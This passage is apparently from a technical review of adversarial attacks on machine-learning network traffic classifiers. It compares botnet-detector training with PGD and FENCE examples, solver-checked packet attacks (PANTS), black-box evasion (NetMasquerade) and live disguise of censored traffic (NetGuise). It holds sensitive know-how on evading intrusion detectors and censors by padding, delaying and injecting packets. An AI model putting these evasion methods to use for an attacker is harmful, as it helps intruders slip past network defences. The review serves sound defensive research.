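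Both attacks could move a record a straight-line distance of up to 12. Dyrmishi and colleagues had divided each feature by its standard deviation, so an attack could reach this limit by moving one feature 12 standard deviations or all 432 features about 0.58 each. The limit is generous. Chernikova and Oprea had tested their own detector using ROC AUC, the chance that it scores a random malicious record above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing). FENCE lowered it from 0.98 to 0.77 at distance 10 and to 0.12 at distance 12.

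Dyrmishi and colleagues checked whether the examples were realistic using rules from *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021), which lists 360 relations between these features, including the limit of 1,500 bytes per packet. All of the FENCE examples obeyed the rules, but none of the PGD examples did.

### Equal protection at an eighth of the cost

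Dyrmishi and colleagues trained detectors for three botnets, Neris, Rbot and Virut, and tested each on a held-out recording. They trained for ten passes through the data, with five attack steps per example. They stopped PGD as soon as the model labelled a record harmless, which is meant to preserve accuracy on ordinary traffic. In the final test, they ran FENCE for 100 steps.

| Botnet | Training | ROC AUC before attack | Robust accuracy against FENCE |
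|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | Ordinary | 97.54 | 0% |
| Neris | PGD | 97.30 | 100% |
| Neris | FENCE | 96.61 | 100% |
| Rbot | Ordinary | 63.52 | 84.85% |
| Rbot | PGD | 63.52 | 100% |
| Rbot | FENCE | 59.64 | 100% |
| Virut | Ordinary | 79.96 | 70.84% |
| Virut | PGD | 78.75 | 100% |
| Virut | FENCE | 71.91 | 100% |

Training on impossible records protected the detectors as well as training on rule-abiding ones, and it cost less ROC AUC on all three botnets. (The paper's discussion gives slightly different figures, such as gains of 96 points for PGD and 95.3 for FENCE, but these also amount to near-total protection.)

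PGD took 0.12 seconds per example and FENCE 0.95. The Neris training set has roughly 1,060 botnet records. If training attacks each record once per pass, ten passes take about 21 minutes with PGD and 2.8 hours with FENCE. PGD therefore saves computer time, but hardly enough to be decisive. It may save more labour, because it comes with standard software libraries, while FENCE requires someone to work out which features belong together and how each depends on the others.

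Realistic examples can take far longer to produce for other kinds of detectors. When Chernikova and Oprea trained a detector of malicious web domains on FENCE examples, each of the 11 passes took about seven hours. The attack's success rate fell from about 98% to 16.5%, so realistic training did not give complete protection. For Windows malware, Dyrmishi and colleagues used AIMED, an attack that alters a program file and runs it in an isolated environment to check that it still works. It took 45.3 seconds per example, more than 22,000 times as long as PGD's 0.002 seconds. Faster, unrealistic examples would have been most useful for malware, but training on them did not work there.

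### Similar directions, or the same region

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the botnet result by the similarity of the two attacks, PGD and FENCE. The average cosine similarity between their changes, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, was 0.88 for Neris, 0.90 for Virut and 0.97 for Rbot. Both attacks also made their largest change to the same feature, the total number of bytes sent on port 443, which normally carries encrypted web traffic. PGD slightly changed all the other changeable features, while FENCE left most of them unchanged. Training on either kind of example could therefore correct a detector that had wrongly learned to treat heavy traffic on this port as harmless.

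The size of the changes fits the explanation less well. Dyrmishi and colleagues divided the distance each attack moved a record by the distance from the original record to the nearest correctly labelled harmless one. For Neris, this ratio averaged 0.12 for PGD and 0.49 for FENCE. FENCE moved records about four times as far, although they call the two attacks similarly aggressive. An example close to the original doesn't by itself teach the model anything about records four times further away. Repeating the attack during training may make up the difference, because PGD has to move records further to fool the model as it improves, and it can continue until it reaches its distance budget.

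The result for malware was the opposite. The original detector labelled 76.25% of the AIMED files correctly. Retraining on PGD examples raised this to 76.83%, while retraining on AIMED examples raised it to 95.24%. The cosine similarity between the two attacks' changes was only 0.39, and AIMED's changes were far larger. Dyrmishi and colleagues also tried MoEvA2, a feature-space attack whose examples all obeyed the listed rules for malware features. Retraining on those examples left the detector at 75.75%, so obeying the rules did not make examples useful for training.

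In the text experiment, the unrealistic attack misspelled words and the realistic one replaced them with synonyms. On film reviews, robust accuracy rose from 5.49% to 9.34% after training on misspellings and to 17.72% after training on synonyms. Yet the two attacks moved the text in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.89, slightly higher than for Neris, and by almost the same relative distance. By these two measures, training on misspellings should have protected the model about as well as PGD protected the Neris detector. The comparison is imperfect because the text measurements use the language model's internal representation of a sentence, but it suggests that similar direction and size do not guarantee similar protection. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that the synonym examples were more widely spread, so the misspellings did not cover some of the regions that the synonyms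 reached.

Coverage also suggests a simpler explanation for the botnet result. PGD can search every record within the shared distance budget of 12, while FENCE can search only those that also obey the rules, so PGD's set contains FENCE's. A model that resists every record in PGD's set must therefore also resist FENCE, whichever directions the attacks tend to take. Training on five-step PGD examples pushes a model toward that resistance, though five steps can't prove that it resists them all. In the malware experiment, PGD's set didn't contain AIMED's, because the PGD examples stayed much closer to the originals than some of the AIMED files did.

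Training with PGD at distance 12 and attacking with FENCE at 16 or 20 could distinguish between the two explanations. If the protection comes from similar directions, some of it should survive beyond 12. If it comes mainly from covering the region within 12, it may fade soon after that distance. The published botnet results all use a budget of 12.

### Where the 100% applies

FENCE edits features and sends no packets. In one example, the attacker evades the Neris detector by adding 12 TCP connections on port 443, each of which sends 87 packets of 1,292 bytes over about seven minutes and receives nothing. For simplicity, Chernikova and Oprea set the replies to zero, assuming that the attacker's outside server does not reply. But ordinary TCP software exchanges packets with the other side before sending data, so a normal program could not make these connections to a server that never replies.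 If the server did reply, the incoming packets would change other features that the detector uses.

Dyrmishi and colleagues count FENCE as realistic because its design is supposed to let the attacker turn every altered record back into traffic. By contrast, *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), which attacks detectors trained on a different traffic collection, enforces eight identities between features but still warns that a matching packet sequence may not exist.

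FENCE only adds connections, which is a sensible way to keep the botnet working, but an operator might also contact infected machines less often or spread the traffic over several of them. The 100% result therefore doesn't cover an attacker who sends less.

The Rbot result is also weak because the detector performed poorly even before any attack. Its ROC AUC was 63.52, meaning it ranked a random botnet record above a random harmless one only 64% of the time. Suppose a detector catches 40 botnet records out of 100. An evasion test normally starts from those 40, so if the detector still catches them all, its robust accuracy is 100%, even though it misses the other 60 without the botnet operator changing anything. Rbot records are also scarce, at 0.25% of the data, or roughly 150 in the training set.

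Detection was good on Neris, so the main uncertainty is false alarms. Robust accuracy is calculated only on malicious records, so a detector that flags everything scores 100%. ROC AUC does not rule this out, because it measures how the model ranks records and does not depend on the alert threshold. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) reports a neural network on the same botnet features that had a ROC AUC of 0.972 but flagged practically every record. Nothing indicates that the PGD-trained Neris detector behaved this way, but the two published measures can't rule it out. Even a small increase in false alarms would matter, because only 407 of the roughly 55,000 records in the Neris test set are malicious. A false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 546 false alarms, more than the number of real detections.

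### Stronger attacks on the same botnet features

FENCE follows gradients, so it may have failed only because training made them less useful, as happened with some image defences. An attack that searches differently helps to check this. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, supplied one in an experiment on the same botnet features. (All three had worked on the Dyrmishi study, so this is a partial replication by an overlapping group.)

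The attack starts with a gradient search that penalises broken rules and repairs what it can. If that fails, it runs a genetic search, which doesn't need gradients. The genetic search combines and mutates a population of altered records, keeping those that best fool the model while staying close to the original and obeying the rules.

The gradient search found no valid evasions against any of five neural networks trained on the botnet data. Testing with this search alone would have shown detection rates above 95% under attack. The genetic search then cut the detection rates of two of the networks, VIME from 95.1% to 40.8% and TabNet from 96.1% to zero. A third network, RLN, still had a detection rate of 94.0% after 100 rounds of search, but this fell to zero when Simonetto and colleagues allowed 1,000 rounds.

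They then trained the networks on PGD examples and repeated the combined attack with its standard 100 rounds. A selection of the results, including those from three other tasks, shows how much the benefit varied:

| Task | Network | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet detection | VIME | 40.8% | 94.0% |
| Botnet detection | TabNet | 0.0% | 0.2% |
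| Phishing detection | TabTransformer | 8.9% | 56.7% |
| Phishing detection | TabNet | 11.0% | 91.8% |
| Credit scoring | RLN | 0.0% | 63.0% |
| Credit scoring | VIME | 2.4% | 10.4% |
| Intensive-care survival | VIME | 50.3% | 52.1% |

The VIME botnet result is the best support for Dyrmishi and colleagues, because the attack works differently from FENCE and had succeeded against the ordinarily trained network. The gain also does not come from more false alarms. *TabularBench* reports that, for these same networks, 99.7% of the records VIME flagged were truly malicious with both ordinary and PGD training. The search may still have been too short, given what happened to RLN between 100 and 1,000 rounds.

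PGD training left TabNet catching only 0.2% of malicious botnet records, even without an attack. On phishing, its measured robustness rose from 11.0% to 91.8%, but the precision and recall in *TabularBench* imply that the share of harmless web addresses it flagged also rose, from about 5% to about 59%. Much of the apparent robustness may come from the detector raising alerts more readily.

*TabularBench* also found that, for models with ordinary training, robustness to unconstrained attacks did not predict robustness to attacks that obey the rules. This is consistent with the botnet result, because training on PGD examples can move a model's decision boundary in a useful direction even when PGD's success rate is a poor predictor of how well the model handles realistic traffic.

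How well an attack searches can matter as much as whether its examples are valid. Using their 2021 framework, Simonetto and colleagues retrained a credit-scoring network on rule-abiding examples from a gradient attack. This only lowered the success rate of MoEvA2, which uses a genetic search, from 97.48% to 94.90%. Retraining on the same number of MoEvA2 examples lowered it to 85.20%. On the botnet data, retraining on MoEvA2 examples cut MoEvA2's success rate from 100% to 0.8%, even though the final attack had four times the distance budget used in training. This suggests that training on rule-abiding examples can protect against attacks with a larger budget, but leaves open whether the same holds for PGD.

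*How to Train your Antivirus* (2024), a study of malware detectors, argues that training should use all the changes an attacker can really make and no others. It warns that training on unrealistic feature edits can leave a model more vulnerable. The malware results of Dyrmishi and colleagues support the argument for realistic training, since only the realistic examples from AIMED helped. They offer little support for the warning, because unrealistic training lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.9 points.

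The "no others" rule looks too strict for botnets. PGD training takes little enough computation to be worth trying, provided the evaluator then measures false alarms and attacks the detector with a method other than PGD. However, none of these botnet experiments sent the altered traffic over a network. Tests with solver-checked packets and host-level changes come closer.

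## Searching only over packet sequences that can be sent

*Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS* (Jin and Apostolaki, 2025) combines a gradient attack with a constraint solver to rule out evasions that the attacker could never send. The tool, PANTS, assumes that the attacker knows everything about the classifier, as Pierazzi and colleagues' attack on Android apps does. But PANTS counts an evasion only when it has found a sequence of packets that obeys the attacker's stated limits.

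### How the solver checks a gradient attack

Let $p$ be a recorded packet sequence with true label $y$, $\phi$ the software that computes features from packets, and $f$ the classifier. If $A(p)$ is the set of sequences that the attacker may turn $p$ into, the attack needs

$$p' \in A(p) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(\phi(p')) \neq y.$$

Gradients can't directly guide a search over $p'$, because $\phi$ is neither invertible nor differentiable. PANTS therefore computes the features $\phi(p)$ first and uses a standard attack to move them towards a wrong label. For neural networks it uses projected gradient descent, and for random forests a method that estimates a gradient by trying small changes. The result is a set of target feature values, some of which may contradict each other.

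PANTS then ranks the features by how much the attack changed them, since the largest changes probably contribute most to fooling the classifier. Starting with the top feature, it calls an SMT solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a list of logical and arithmetic conditions or shows that none exist. The conditions include the requested feature value, the rules of network protocols, the attacker's permitted actions and limits meant to keep the traffic useful. If a packet sequence exists, PANTS keeps the feature and adds the next one; otherwise, it drops the feature and tries the next. Finally, it computes the features of each sequence it found and gives them to the classifier, because some sequences may still be classified correctly.

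In an invented example, a flow has three packets of 500, 400 and 600 bytes, with waits of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 seconds before them. The attacker sends the first and third packets and can pad them or delay them by up to 0.2 seconds in total, which is 20% of the flow's duration. The gradient attack sets targets of 300 bytes for the mean packet size, 0.6 seconds for the longest wait and 0.4 seconds for the mean wait. Padding can't shrink packets, so the solver finds no sequence that meets the size target, and PANTS drops it. Delaying the third packet by 0.2 seconds meets both timing targets. The classifier then receives a flow with the target timing but the original packet sizes, which it may or may not mislabel.

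If the solver finds no solution, no permitted sequence has those particular feature values, but a sequence with other values might still evade the classifier. The success rate of PANTS is therefore a lower bound on what the stated attacker could achieve, as with any heuristic search.

Long flows force PANTS to search less than the full set. When the solver runs out of time, PANTS cuts the flow into chunks and solves them separately, giving up on some whole-flow features such as the number of distinct packet sizes. Injected packets are the hardest case, because each arrangement of new packets among the old ones needs its own run. For a flow of $k$ packets and up to $j$ injected ones, the number of runs is

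$$\sum_{m=0}^{j}\binom{m+k}{m},$$

which for ten packets and 20 injections comes to about 85 million. PANTS injects packets only at the end of each chunk instead, so it can miss evasions that the threat model permits. Jin and Apostolaki report that doubling the number of chunks from 10 to 20 changed the success rate by 3%.

### End-host and in-path attackers

The end-host attacker controls the client or the server. This could be an app developer who wants ordinary traffic to pass for online gaming, so that the network sends it over a faster route. The in-path attacker controls something between the two ends, such as a compromised router, and can hold packets back but can't rewrite encrypted ones without someone noticing. Both act on one direction of the traffic:

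| Change | End-host attacker | In-path attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Delay packets | Up to 20% of the flow's original duration in total | The same |
| Add dummy content | To at most 20% of packets | No |
| Inject packets | At most 20 | No |

These percentages are a proxy for whether the traffic still works. Jin and Apostolaki point out that delaying packets in an internet call might fool a classifier but also make the call unusable. They rely on the 20% limit to prevent this, and they worked on recordings without sending any altered traffic. The limit is hardest to defend for their task of estimating a video call's resolution from one-second samples. A delay of 0.2 seconds within one second could itself degrade the picture, and the original label might then no longer be correct.

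Both attackers also see the complete flow before they change its first packet, an advantage that someone altering live traffic doesn't have.

### Success rates on three tasks

The other two tasks were to detect VPN traffic (8,577 flows) and to identify which of 18 mobile apps produced a flow (7,134 flows). None of the three datasets is an intrusion dataset, so the results apply to intrusion detectors only by analogy. For each task, Jin and Apostolaki trained four models. A basic neural network and a random forest used computed features, while a transformer and a convolutional network read the sizes, directions and timing of the first 400 packets directly.

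The PANTS paper defines the attack success rate as the number of valid evasions divided by the number of original samples. The median over all tasks, models and attackers was 35.31% for PANTS, 19.57% for Amoeba, a black-box attack that learns by trial and error, and 10.31% for BAP, a white-box attack that trains a generator to alter each packet separately. The paper's headline claim is that PANTS is 70% more likely than Amoeba and twice as likely as BAP to find an evasion, but dividing these medians makes it 80% more likely than Amoeba and 3.4 times as likely as BAP. BAP works on only two of the four models.

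A median over such different cases is a poor guide to any one of them. When the task was identifying apps, the end-host attacker succeeded on 81.12% of attempts against the basic neural network, 94.25% against the convolutional network and 99.80% against the transformer. Jin and Apostolaki describe the classifiers as 70.33% vulnerable in a blog post, but don't explain how they averaged. The classifiers identified apps with only 77–82% accuracy before any attack, so anyone reusing the success rate should state whether flows that the model already mislabelled count as evasions.

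PANTS's success rate varied less between runs than that of the other two methods, with an average standard deviation of 0.77, compared with 3.12 for Amoeba and 2.61 for BAP. Amoeba's success rate against one transformer ranged from 76.15% to 93.45% between runs, so a single Amoeba run is a poor basis for comparing two classifiers.

### The 52.7% improvement in robustness

Jin and Apostolaki also used the packet sequences for training. Standard adversarial training replaces the original examples with attacked ones from the start. They instead trained each model normally, generated altered sequences against it, added these to the original data, continued training and repeated the cycle. They included permitted sequences that had failed to fool the model, because these lie close to its decision boundary. Then they attacked the retrained models with all three methods:

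| Source of the added examples | Improvement against PANTS | Against Amoeba | Against BAP | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PANTS | 57.65% | 49.98% | 50.52% | 52.72% |
| Amoeba | 20.89% | 36.89% | 7.50% | 21.76% |

The advertised 52.7% is the mean of the first row. Jin and Apostolaki give no formula for "improvement", but it is probably the relative fall in the success rate. BAP's median success rate before retraining was only 10.31%, which leaves little room for an average fall of 50 percentage points. If the fall is relative, an attack that used to succeed on 40 flows in 100 would still succeed on about 19.

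The improvement came with little loss of accuracy. The lowest accuracy among the VPN detectors was 89.0% before retraining and 86.0% afterwards. The drop was similar for app identification, and there was none for video resolution.

In app identification, adding traffic from NetShare, a generator that imitates ordinary traffic, hardly improved robustness, so extra data alone does not explain the gain. Adding unrealistic examples from projected gradient descent did not help either, although such examples completely protected the detector in the botnet experiment. Jin and Apostolaki found that standard adversarial training with projected gradient descent did protect their models, but made them less accurate. Unrealistic examples can therefore help these classifiers too, depending on how they are used in training.

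### Attackers with larger budgets than in training

The botnet experiment left open whether protection against the attacker used in training extends to a stronger one. Jin and Apostolaki retrained two app classifiers against the end-host attacker and tested them against 16 attackers with different knowledge and limits. One attacker could delay, pad and inject twice as much as the attacker in training, and could also split packets. Against it, the retrained basic neural network was 72% more robust than the original. If that again means a relative fall in attack success, an attack that had succeeded on 90 flows in 100 would now succeed on about 25.

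The retrained model had evidently learned more than the exact limits of 20%. Jin and Apostolaki suggest that training made it rely less on features that match the labels only by coincidence. Their evidence comes from two models on one task, though, and splitting packets was the only new kind of action. The result doesn't show how well the classifier would perform if the developer rewrote the app to exchange different messages. Jin and Apostolaki say they offer no guarantee against all attacks.

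### Full access, computing time and jitter

PANTS requires full access to the model, which real attackers rarely have. This is less of a problem for a test, because the operator who runs it often owns the classifier, and Jin and Apostolaki argue that nobody should rely on an attacker's ignorance. An operator who bought a closed product can train a substitute and attack that. For most pairings of models in Jin and Apostolaki's app experiment, more than half of the sequences that fooled one model also fooled the other, counting only flows that both had classified correctly. A low success rate through a substitute would be weak evidence of safety, because it might only mean that the two models differ.

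Solving also takes time. PANTS produces about 1.7 samples per second, but only about 0.3 when the in-path attacker faces models that use computed features, because the conditions are harder to satisfy. Producing one sample for each of the roughly 5,700 training flows in the app dataset would take just under an hour at the faster rate and more than five hours at the slower one, which is acceptable for an operator who seldom retrains the classifier. Jin and Apostolaki estimate that repeating all their experiments would take weeks on five machines, and they offer a reduced set that takes about 46 hours of computing.

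The computation such attacks require matters more when someone uses it to argue that they are unlikely in practice. In *The Role of Learning in Attacking Intrusion Detection Systems*, Domico, Noirot Ferrand and McDaniel (2026) say that attacks relying on complex optimisation are impractical in many real settings. They respond by training an agent in advance to evade detectors without solving an optimisation problem during the attack. An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that slow optimisation will protect the network.

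Jitter, the random variation in how long packets take to arrive, is a more serious gap. In the three-packet example, the solver sets the longest wait to exactly 0.6 seconds. If the classifier changes its classification at 0.59 seconds and jitter shortens the wait by 0.02, the evasion fails. Jin and Apostolaki did not test the effect of jitter, so nobody knows how many of their evasions would work on a real network. An evaluator could randomly vary each solution's timing within the range measured on the network and count only the sequences that still evade the classifier most of the time.

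### Replaying edited attacks

Researchers edited packets to test intrusion detectors well before PANTS. *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker that keeps every original packet in order and may only change the timing and add new packets. The added packets influence the detector's statistics but are meant not to affect the victim. A neural network first generates feature vectors that look harmless and lie close to the malicious ones. A search then tries many edits and keeps those whose features come closest to one of these vectors. The search considers only permitted edits, so it needs no solver, but the features it reaches may be some distance from the target.

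The attacker never sees the detector's answers. In the main test they know which features it uses, and in a harder version they know none of them. The target was Kitsune, a detector that learns what normal traffic looks like. The table shows how far the number of original malicious packets that it flagged fell:

| Attack | Features known | No features known |
|---|---|---|
| Mirai botnet scan | 99.42% | 83.46% |
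| Fuzzing (sending malformed input) | 98.69% | 82.68% |
| Port scan | 97.66% | 35.56% |
| SSDP flood | 78.53% | 53.19% |
| Password guessing | 71.81% | 49.50% |
| Distributed flood | 55.94% | 33.06% |

For the results in the first column, the attacker could add one packet for every two originals and stretch the traffic to up to five times its original duration, whereas PANTS allows only 1.2 times. Han and colleagues found that tighter limits of one added packet for every five originals and twice the original duration lowered evasion by 20 to 30 percentage points in most cases. The distributed flood was the hardest to hide because its traffic was so abnormal that the permitted edits often couldn't bring it close enough to normal.

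Han and colleagues did send the edited traffic. They rebuilt the test networks with virtual machines, replayed the original and edited recordings, and compared the results. In the botnet recording, for example, the malware had found eight open devices, so the edited scan had to find eight too. They report that every attack kept its effect, although the floods lost bandwidth. Their time limit would allow a flood to slow to a fifth of its original rate, so a company with a stronger server would need to test again whether the slower flood still works.

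This check is more demanding than confirming that the packets arrive. In a master's thesis, *Adversarial Traffic Modifications for the Network Intrusion Detection Domain*, Simidžioski (2021) also replayed edited recordings in a virtual machine. The target network received most of the packets correctly, but Simidžioski left open whether the attacks still worked.

In Han and colleagues' threat model, the attacker edits only traffic from devices under its control. Those edits would still require software that can hold back packets and insert crafted ones, which malware with an ordinary user's rights often can't do. A replay tool sent the traffic in the experiment, so Verkerken and colleagues' objection to edited recordings also applies here.

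### Learning from blocked and delivered traffic

*A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents NetMasquerade, an attack that assumes far less knowledge than PANTS. The attacker knows nothing about the model, its features or its training data, and learns only whether the detector let the traffic through. The attack therefore requires a detector that blocks traffic, because one that silently alerts an analyst would give the attacker no feedback.

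A language-model-like network first learns the typical sizes and timing of ordinary packets from public recordings. A second, smaller model then decides where to change the malicious flow, and the first fills in values that look ordinary. Each step either changes the delay before one packet or inserts a packet with no function, and no flow goes through more than ten steps. Liu and colleagues tested 12 attacks against six detectors, and on average 96.65% of malicious flows escaped detection. The lowest rate for any combination was 74.75%. (For Kitsune the text gives an average of 99.1%, but only the 91.77% in the results table fits the overall mean.)

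That average isn't comparable with the 35.31% median for PANTS, so the two figures are not evidence that less knowledge makes attacks more successful. The tasks, models and permitted changes all differ, and the PANTS median includes in-path attackers who can't inject anything. The average shows that withholding the model's details would not have protected these six detectors, although the attack needed queries to succeed. Against one detector, it reached 35.6% of its final success rate after 200 queries and 88.9% after 1,000.

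Liu and colleagues transmitted the altered packets on their own test equipment and did not attack a detector in real use. They replayed malicious traffic from existing datasets, so the evidence that the attacks still worked is mostly indirect. NetMasquerade does not change the contents of the original packets, which should preserve an attack that depends on those contents. For two kinds of flood, Liu and colleagues found that the distribution of bandwidth was almost identical before and after the changes. They report no test of whether a victim's server went down or a botnet still received its commands. Han and colleagues' replay is better evidence on whether altered attacks still work.

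The sending equipment also affects who could carry out this attack. Liu and colleagues used a server with a fast network card and special software to keep the gaps between packets accurate to microseconds, because the card would otherwise have sent packets in bursts. The attacker in their threat model controls a botnet, and an infected home router or camera may not be able to time packets that precisely. A test on such devices would show how much of the 96.65% depends on the laboratory hardware.

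*DeepRed* (Hajizadeh, Golchin and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from the attacker's own software, with a test framework built around a command-and-control channel, the connection through which an intruder directs a compromised machine. The framework generates changes that obey internet protocols and can be made to individual packets. In its most restricted form, it alters a single feature of a single packet. The tests covered detectors with different features, training data and processing, and the attack still worked after the changes. Detection rates fell by up to 20%, far less than NetMasquerade's evasion rates would suggest. The two studies differ too much in their detectors and permitted changes to say which figure is more typical. But an attacker who runs both ends of a channel can plausibly make DeepRed's changes, because they can be made without relying on the victim's server.

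## Disguising a connection before its later packets are known

Jin and Apostolaki's attackers know the whole flow in advance, but someone disguising live traffic has to send each packet before the later ones exist and can't revise it afterwards. *NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) measured how much this limit weakens an attack by running the same attack with and without it.

The attacker in Wu and colleagues' study is an internet user trying to get past a censor. The censor uses a traffic classifier to identify the application behind each connection from its first 30 packets, and blocks some applications. The user wants the classifier to label blocked traffic as one chosen allowed application, such as video streaming. The study calls the share of connections that get the chosen label the "targeted evasion rate". The user never queries the censor's classifier, but trains NetGuise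 against a substitute classifier, using separately collected traffic. The study did not test an intrusion detector, though malware that imitates ordinary traffic faces the same problem.

### Adding bytes and delay with a relay's help

NetGuise can pad a packet or hold it back. It can't shrink a packet, because the contents still have to arrive, and it can't send a packet before the application has produced it. Suppose packet $t$ has size $s_t$ and follows the previous packet after a gap $g_t$. NetGuise chooses an amount of padding $p_t$ and a delay $d_t$, which turn these into a new size $s'_t$ and a new gap $g'_t$:

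$$s'_t = s_t + p_t, \qquad g'_t = g_t + d_t, \qquad \text{with } p_t \ge 0 \text{ and } d_t \ge 0.$$

No packet may exceed 1,500 bytes. Over the whole window, padding may add at most 30% to the original bytes, and delays may add at most 50% to the original duration. The rules also forbid inserting, deleting, splitting or reordering packets.

Some disguises are therefore much easier than others. In one of the datasets, command-and-control packets average 218 bytes and streaming packets 685, so padding command-and-control packets brings their sizes closer to those of streaming. Disguising streaming as command-and-control traffic would require smaller packets, which padding can't produce. Even in the easier direction, 30% more bytes raises the average from 218 to at most 283. Yet when NetGuise had access to all 30 packets, the classifier labelled 85.8% of these connections as streaming. Wu and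 colleagues describe the padded sizes as closely following those of real streaming, which is hard to reconcile with that limit. The disguise probably changed the classifier's label without bringing the average packet size close to that of streaming.

NetGuise's timing rule, which never lets it shorten a gap between packets, is stricter than it needs to be. Suppose a program sends three packets at 0, 100 and 200 milliseconds. Delaying only the second packet by 50 milliseconds changes the gaps from 100 and 100 to 150 and 50, so the second gap shrinks even though no packet leaves early. NetGuise's action set therefore omits some disguises that a real user could produce.

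The user's device controls only the packets it sends. The rest come from a server that has no reason to cooperate, so NetGuise assumes that a relay beyond the censor pads and delays the replies. This is reasonable because many anti-censorship tools already use a relay. The additions must also be removed before the application processes the data. *Adversarial Network Traffic* (Sadeghzadeh, Shiravi and Jalili, 2020) suggests using either a proxy or applications designed to remove them. Malware reporting to its operator's server could have similar help, but a port scan could not.

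### Thirty packets at once or one at a time

In the full-window version, the trained generator $G$ receives all 30 packets and chooses all 30 actions together. In the packet-by-packet version, it receives only the packets so far, with placeholders for the rest:

$$(a_1,\dots,a_{30}) = G(x_1,\dots,x_{30}) \qquad \text{or} \qquad a_t = G(x_1,\dots,x_t,\ \text{placeholders}).$$

Here $x_t$ is the size, direction and timing of packet $t$, and $a_t$ is its padding and delay. The generator still outputs an action for every position, but NetGuise applies only the current one. With the full window, NetGuise can reserve padding for packet 20 if that packet will affect the classifier most, but when it works packet by packet, it has to set the padding for packet 3 before packet 20 is known.

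Wu and colleagues do not claim that a user could run the full-window version live, and they note that it would have to hold back the whole window before releasing the first packet. Waiting would not work for most connections, because many of the 30 packets are replies that the server sends only after it receives the user's first packet.

They replayed 200 finished full-window disguises through a virtual network, and 80.1% still received the intended label. The success rate fell by about 3 percentage points for disguises that relied mainly on timing and by about 1.5 for the others. The timing noise was only about 2 milliseconds, so the replay doesn't show how the disguises would fare on a busier network.

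### Changes prepared before the connection starts

Earlier researchers avoided the need for later packets by making changes that did not depend on the connection at all. Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr (2020), in *Blind Adversarial Network Perturbations*, looked for a single change $\delta$ that would mislead a classifier $f$ on as many connections as possible:

$$\max_{\delta} \sum_{x \in D} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big),$$

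where $D$ is a collection of recorded traffic and $L$ grows as the classifier's answer moves away from its original one. For example, $\delta$ might always insert an outgoing packet after the tenth packet and another after the twenty-fifth. The sender computes it in advance and applies it as each new connection proceeds. Image researchers had already found such "universal" changes for pictures.

Nasr and colleagues wanted to protect users of Tor, an anonymity network, from observers who infer which websites they visit. One of their targets, Deep Fingerprinting, identifies the site from packet directions alone. Inserting 500 dummy packets, or 11% extra traffic, cut its accuracy from 92% to about 8%. They trained a generator to produce many different $\delta$s rather than a single one, so that an observer can't simply learn to recognise the change. They proposed that the Tor program on the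 user's computer and the first relay apply the changes together, the same arrangement that NetGuise assumes.

Sadeghzadeh and colleagues prepared their changes in advance because two parties create a flow and neither knows all of it at the start, and because the later packets in a chat or a call depend on what people do next. They made a short burst of dummy packets for each type of traffic and added it near the beginning of every flow. With five dummies of chosen sizes added, a classifier recognised fewer than 12% of chat, email and BitTorrent flows. Dummies with random sizes also worked very well on these three types, so much of that result reflects a fragile classifier. For file transfers, streaming and calls, the chosen sizes did much better than random ones.

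A blind change uses no information about the connection's packets, even those that have already passed. The packet-by-packet version of NetGuise can adapt to the packets that have passed, so comparing the two gives some idea of how much knowing about those packets helps the attacker.

### The fall from 82.0% to 33.2%

Wu and colleagues used two datasets for the comparison. VANT contains five types of traffic inside VPN tunnels, and UTMobileNet contains mobile app traffic. The strongest packet-by-packet alternative on average was BAP, a version of Nasr and colleagues' blind method that, like NetGuise, could only pad and delay packets.

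| Dataset | NetGuise, full window | NetGuise, packet by packet | BAP, packet by packet |
|---|---|---|---|
| VANT | 82.0% | 33.2% | 15.48% |
| UTMobileNet | 81.8% | 5.6% | 4.11% |

Hiding the later packets cut NetGuise's success rate on VANT by about three fifths, but it still succeeded about twice as often as the blind method. On UTMobileNet, NetGuise lost almost all of its success, falling to 5.6%, which is only slightly better than the 3.2% that random padding and delay achieved.

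The full-window rates are means over four classifiers that each use 30 packets, while the packet-by-packet rates are means over decisions after 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 packets. This mismatch explains little of the difference between the two sets of rates. NetGuise's best packet-by-packet rate at any of those points was 37.86% on VANT, and its rate at 30 packets on UTMobileNet was 7.11%, slightly below BAP's 7.28%.

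BAP never uses later packets, so hiding them should not change its results, which makes it a useful check on the comparison. On VANT, BAP reached 18.5% in the full-window test and 18.6% packet by packet at 30 packets. On UTMobileNet, it fell from 22.2% to 7.28%, so something besides time order must have differed between the two tests on that dataset. The difference may have been the choice of target applications, because the share of BAP's connections that escaped their original label hardly changed (35.9% and 34.57%). Part of NetGuise's fall on UTMobileNet may have the same cause, so the VANT comparison is more trustworthy.

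Two details could make the packet-by-packet rates too high. NetGuise imitates a reference connection from the target application, which it chooses by comparing candidates with the user's whole 30-packet window. The delay limit is also a percentage of the window's duration, which is unknown until the window ends. Wu and colleagues do not explain how the packet-by-packet version handles either. On VANT, that version added 49.91% delay on average, and getting just under the 50% limit would be difficult without knowing the duration in advance.

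Targeted evasion is also a stricter measure than necessary for a user who would accept any allowed label. When NetGuise worked packet by packet, 56.32% of its VANT connections and 41.89% of its UTMobileNet connections lost their original label. Some of these may have received the label of another blocked application, so the share that would get past the censor is between the targeted rate and these percentages.

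### Why the full-window rate is not an upper bound

Wu and colleagues call the full-window setting an "upper bound" on how far a user can disguise early traffic. There is a sound idea behind this. Let $V_{\text{all}}$ be the highest success rate that any method could reach under the same rules if it knew all 30 packets, and let $V_{\text{past}}$ be the highest rate for methods that know only the packets so far. A method with all the packets can always ignore the later ones, so

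$$V_{\text{past}} \le V_{\text{all}}.$$

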